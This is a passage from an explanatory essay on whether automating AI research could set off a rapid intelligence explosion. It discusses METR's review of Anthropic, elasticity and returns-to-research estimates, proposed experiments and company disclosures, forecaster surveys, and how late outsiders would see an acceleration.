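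Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

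### How each side reads the figures

A sceptic can point out that Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to a quarter of it in half a year, while the public index barely departed from its trend. If so, each additional step of automation brings little progress, and the feedback loop needs to become several times stronger, as Naam argues. METR's findings are consistent with this view. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, and METR concluded, in McCandlish's summary, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

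Someone who expects an explosion can answer that the sceptics were looking at old models. METR's result also exceeded what many informed people had predicted. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a METR study in August 2025, experts put the median chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20 percent, and superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, put it at 8 percent. METR now says it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic had already sped up threefold, although that speed-up is a different quantity from growth in effective compute.

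METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But the report finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

thezvi goes further and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. He quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd that, on Anthropic's trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These forecasts assume that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the first quarter. If it includes most of the decisions that require research taste, the share could level off well before 100 percent.

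Even the most dramatic survey figures don't settle whether the loop is strong enough. The reported uplift doubled from about 6 with Mythos 5 to about 12 with Anthropic's best unreleased model. With Cunningham and colleagues' inputs, doubling research productivity is enough only if the newer model scores less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. If it scores 9 points higher, productivity rises about 8 percent per point, slightly below the 9 percent they calculated in September.

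## Observations that would settle the dispute

Most of these disagreements are about quantities that someone could measure. The table gives one measurement for each dispute.

| Dispute | What to measure | Favours an explosion | Counts against one | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | Growth of software efficiency divided by growth of research effort, inside a company | Well above 1 after allowing for fixed chips | Below 1 after the same allowance | Only with public data |
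| Need for compute | Elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments | Above 1, or experiments need less compute as software improves | Well below 1, with no such saving | Once, inconclusively |
| Small experiments | Whether ideas keep their ranking in larger runs | The best ideas in small runs stay best | The ranking changes | For a few inventions, at small sizes |
| Research taste | Accuracy in predicting the results of large experiments | AI beats the best researchers | AI gets better at coding but not at this | Only in smaller tests |
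| Spending on AI researchers | Extra progress when spending on one model doubles | Steady gains over several factors of ten | A plateau that new models barely raise | In one contest, with one run per model |
| Ceilings on efficiency | Gains from a training run of fixed size | Gains continue at a similar research cost | Costs rise steeply for every part of the software | Mainly for old, modest levels of ability |
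| Real-world data | Progress in fields left out of training | Other fields keep up with AI research | Only practised skills improve | Partly, within computing |
| Broad deployment | Order in which AI takes over jobs | AI research comes years before most office work | Office work comes first | Not yet |
| Feedback in 2026 | Gain in research productivity per point on Epoch AI's index | Above about 15 percent | Well below that, and not rising | Only from staff surveys |

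The rows on data and deployment mostly concern what an explosion would produce and how much it would matter, rather than whether it would happen.

Proponents already have some encouraging evidence on research taste. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But testing such predictions on experiments near the size of a frontier training run is expensive, and only a few companies could do it.

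### Ho and Whitfill's experiments

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued that researchers had learned most of what they could from existing data and should start running experiments. They proposed measuring how much software progress comes from data, how much a shortage of compute slows researchers down, and how well improvements found in small training runs work in large ones.

Better data accounted for about two thirds of the gain in the small experiment on Patel's website, which was designed to isolate the effect of data. Ho and Whitfill said that such a result could make them think an explosion less likely, though they noted that AI might itself learn to improve the data. A more decisive experiment would therefore test whether the gains continue when AI agents improve a dataset over several rounds without new human examples.

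The companies with the most chips also attract many of the best researchers, so the effects of compute and talent are hard to separate in the historical record. If a company assigned compute budgets to similar teams by lottery, differences in ability would roughly average out. If the teams with ten times the compute then made progress twice as fast, the exponent on compute would be log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, meaning that 1 percent more compute raises the pace of progress by about 0.3 percent.

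In an online discussion in early 2025, Greenblatt guessed, partly from poll answers, that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which gives an exponent of 0.4 on compute. Ho and Whitfill derived a much higher weight, two thirds, from OpenAI's spending. A trial could show which estimate is closer.

For the experiments on scale, researchers would take improvements discovered in small runs and test them in steadily larger ones. The results matter most at the frontier, where hardly anyone can afford to run the tests. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this, and they don't expect experiments to settle everything, because the underlying model of research might still be wrong.

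They also suggest checking whether software progress comes mostly from the companies with the most chips or from the same few people. This would be much cheaper, but the best researchers often choose to work at those companies, so the answer could be hard to interpret.

One reader doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and wanted to study what keeps AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for many examples and its inability to keep learning on the job. Such a study would help predict when automation will arrive, but not how fast progress would be afterwards, which a randomised trial is meant to measure.

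### Asking research managers

A trial that varied both labour and compute could measure how well one replaces the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each, but note that this would be expensive. A company could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. Cheaper still, someone could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with:

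- twice the researchers and the same compute,
- twice the compute and the same researchers,
- twice as much of both.

Suppose a manager estimates gains of 1.2 times and 1.5 times from increasing researchers and compute separately, and 2 times from increasing both. If the elasticity of substitution were 1, the first two gains would multiply to give the third. They multiply to only 1.8, so researchers and compute are worth more together than their separate effects suggest, and the elasticity must be below 1.

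The CES function from the discussion of scarce compute gives the exact value. If a and b are the first two answers, and doubling both inputs doubles progress, then

a^ρ + b^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

For this manager, the nonzero solution is ρ = −1, because 1/1.2 + 1/1.5 and 1 + 1/2 both equal 1.5. The elasticity, 1/(1 − ρ), is therefore 0.5. The manager's answers also imply a weight of two thirds on compute, so even unlimited researchers with the same compute could make progress only 1.5 times as fast.

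The third answer might be lower than 2 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If it were 1.6, for example, λ would be log₂(1.6), or 0.68, and the first two answers would have to be raised to the power of 1/λ before going into the formula. The simple check still works if the product is compared with 1.6.

The survey's weakness is that very different elasticities produce nearly the same answers. In the next table, compute always has a weight of two thirds, and doubling both inputs doubles progress.

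| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Product of the two | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.50 times | 1.80 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 2.00 | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 1.30 times | 1.63 times | 2.11 | 16 times |

A manager would have to tell a 20 percent gain from a 30 percent gain to distinguish a loop that stalls from one that might not. Averaging many managers' answers would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Asking about a hundredfold increase in researchers would separate the cases easily, but no manager has experienced one.

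A company could fill that gap with AI agents by fixing the chips available for experiments and varying the amount of agent labour a hundredfold. METR's NanoGPT runs didn't do this, because each agent's thinking and experiments drew on the same budget. The result would apply only to agents as capable as those tested, though, and a plateau might mean that the agents had run out of good ideas rather than chips.

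The three questions also don't cover whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training run, and Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on this. A fourth question for managers could be how much their progress would slow if the company's largest run became ten times bigger but their own compute stayed the same.

### What companies could disclose

Companies could answer some of these questions from their accounts. Cunningham and colleagues think the biggest unknowns are how fast software efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide research spending, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. They would like spending figures for staff, data, experiments and the computing that runs AI researchers. They found no public data on spending for that computing.

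Company data would be more useful if it gave more detail than total headcount and number of chips. Staff figures should separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones. Figures for experiments should show how spending changes over time and differs between research areas. Companies could also publish how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, for which estimates are poor.

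Total spending would help measure research effort only if it were adjusted with a suitable price index, because compute gets cheaper every year and wages don't. Suppose a company triples its research spending, two thirds of which goes on compute. If compute becomes 30 percent cheaper and wages rise by 10 percent, real research effort grows about 3.7-fold. If software efficiency also triples, r is about 0.84, whereas unadjusted spending would give 1.

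Companies may refuse to publish such figures because competitors could use them. In the discussion in early 2025, Greenblatt suggested that companies give Epoch AI their data on staff, experiments and software progress, and that Epoch publish only the final estimate. He thought the companies were somewhat unlikely to agree. METR's later review of Anthropic shows that a company may give outsiders this kind of access, though readers then have to trust conclusions drawn from evidence they can't see.

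Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports. Some reports would help estimate how likely an explosion is, using much the same spending data. Others would help detect its start by tracking AI's share of research contributions and the pace of software progress. A third set would cover human oversight, including how companies decide to use new AI systems internally and what happens when those systems misbehave. For incident reports, Chan and colleagues draw on *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and four others.

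Existing laws and codes either don't adequately cover a company's internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators it must report, according to Chan and colleagues. Some companies track a few indicators voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

### If the supply of chips slowed

A slowdown in chip supply is plausible, and it could provide a test that no company would choose to run. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also cite a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, on the economic limits to further growth.

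Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI suggest how much software progress would slow if the company's stock of chips stopped growing while its staff kept growing 2.3-fold a year. With an elasticity of 1, research effort would grow 1.3-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. If β is also 1, the rate of software progress would fall from threefold a year to about 1.9-fold after twelve months, and eventually to about 1.3-fold.

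If researchers couldn't replace experiments at all, the rate after twelve months would be about 1.7-fold. If AI labour or experiments that needed less compute made up for the missing chips, it would stay near threefold. One year of data might therefore show whether scarce chips matter, but would reveal little about whether they impose a hard limit. Even the larger difference would be difficult for outsiders to detect, because Ho's interval for the current rate runs from 2 to 50.

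Other things would probably change during a chip shortage. A company could move chips from its customers to its researchers, which would hide the shortage for a while. If the shortage came from a lack of money, the company might also stop hiring. The most informative case would be a shortage that affected some companies but not others with similar staff.

### What participants said would change their minds

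Few people in the debate have said in advance which results would change their minds. Ho and Whitfill's statement about data is one of the clearest exceptions. Neither Davidson nor Naam appears to have published a comparable test, although Davidson became more confident that labour can replace compute after Greenblatt's historical argument.

In his 2025 exchange with Lambert, Greenblatt suggested watching what happens once AI can do all the engineering in AI research. He expected software progress to become 3 to 5 times as fast, and overall progress perhaps 2 to 4 times as fast. He called this a good "warning sign" and a useful focus for future arguments. If a company automated its engineering but its software progress barely sped up, that would count against his view, though he didn't say how far he would revise it.

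Lambert proposed watching whether research gets a shrinking share of compute. Greenblatt accepted that companies' reluctance to put all their compute into research was some evidence of low returns, but he thought the returns might be very different after full automation. They would therefore probably disagree about what a small share meant.

A reader asked Lambert whether he would reconsider if AI got impressive results in neural architecture search, the automatic design of neural networks. He replied that such results would help improve models, but that big jumps in performance come from something more fundamental. He therefore treats this kind of evidence as insufficient, but he doesn't name any that would be enough.

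In early 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project pressed another sceptic to name a test. The sceptic suggested AI inventing a new field of science. Kokotajlo objected that once anyone saw that happen, there probably wouldn't be much time left to act.

The sceptic then proposed three conditions. A system should be able to solve harder and harder research problems, practically without limit, as it gets more time to think. Longer thinking should help much more than running many attempts in parallel. And the system should need little or no extra human attention as the work gets longer.

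The second condition is needed because a system can look better at long problems just by making thousands of attempts and choosing the most common answer. METR's 2026 contest runs come fairly close to this test, but METR didn't compare longer thinking with more attempts. In those runs, the agents' gains flattened after a few thousand dollars of spending.

Kokotajlo then suggested another milestone, in which an AI system would carry out a safety research project using his notes and only a 20-minute conversation each day. The sceptic thought AI would probably reach this milestone at about the same time as his own, but he found it less convincing because a system might learn to handle projects of one length without being able to handle longer ones.

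### Forecasts that depend on test results

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic approach in August 2025, with a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters, described in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). The participants estimated how likely a rapid acceleration and large effects on society would be if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results in evaluations. Comparing the answers can show which results people would find persuasive, before anyone has a reason to explain them away.

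In this survey, the median probability that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029 was 20 percent among specialists and 8 percent among superforecasters. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a threefold acceleration would mean roughly thousandfold growth in a year. More chips could contribute to that growth, so the question wasn't only about software. With so few participants, one or two different answers could have moved either median.

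People who start this far apart can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose an evaluation result is four times as likely if a threefold acceleration is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave the acceleration a 20 percent chance should move to 50 percent, and someone who gave it 8 percent should move to about 26 percent. After a second, independent result of the same strength, they should be at 80 and about 58 percent.

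### Early signs and late ones

The strongest evidence for a software-only explosion would be software progress that kept accelerating while a company's chips and human staff stayed the same. But by then the explosion would already have started. Surveys, randomised trials, tests of research taste and spending data could provide earlier evidence, but each measures only part of the feedback loop, and researchers would need a model to connect the results.

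Some of the proposed definitions describe only the end of the process. In 2026, commenting on his review for Epoch AI, Ho suggested asking for the probability that training efficiency improves by a factor of more than 100,000 in under a year. A reader pointed out that this restates the question of whether progress will be very fast and doesn't help explain why it would be. Ho agreed, and said he used the definition to ask how much a shortage of compute changes the probability. Chan and colleagues say that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky and needs more work.

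Cunningham and colleagues particularly want to track the strength of the whole feedback loop as an early sign. They call estimating this strength, and extrapolating when it might pass the threshold, "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether acceleration will sustain itself. A rising trend could give some warning even if the exact level were uncertain.

Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort assumes steady growth, so the method works best before an acceleration. If a company suddenly got ten times as much AI labour, measured effort would jump at once but software would take time to respond, so the estimate of r would be much too low. However, the software response over the following months would help researchers estimate λ and β separately.

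Outsiders would see an acceleration late. The next table illustrates this with Chan and colleagues' seventeen-month example, assuming the public sees each improvement three months after the company does.

| Months after full automation | Pace inside the company | Pace visible to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 15 | 4.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 17 | 9.5 times | 3.8 times |

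The delay matters little in the first half year, when the acceleration is hard to distinguish from noise. It matters most near the end. A company might also delay releases longer as its models became more dangerous or more valuable to keep unreleased.

Even a visible acceleration can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on three measures jumped when reasoning models arrived, then continued 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Other accelerating curves also fitted each of these measures well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Companies started using more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer at about the same time, so the trend alone can't show what caused the change.

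Public contests avoid some of the secrecy. In April 2026, METR could classify human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun because the contestants' work is public. But the model trained in the contest is tiny, and companies don't have to enter their best systems.

The most useful evidence has to come from companies that have reasons to distort it. A company might exaggerate AI's contribution to impress investors, or play it down to avoid regulation. It can do either without giving a false number, by changing what counts as work led by AI or by choosing which benchmarks to report. Fixing the definitions in advance and repeating the same measurement every few months would make such distortion harder.

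Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider going further by placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. Auditors could check staff's claims against experiment records and see internal models before the public does. They would still need an agreed threshold for raising the alarm, and in the seventeen-month example the pace doubles between months 15 and 17.
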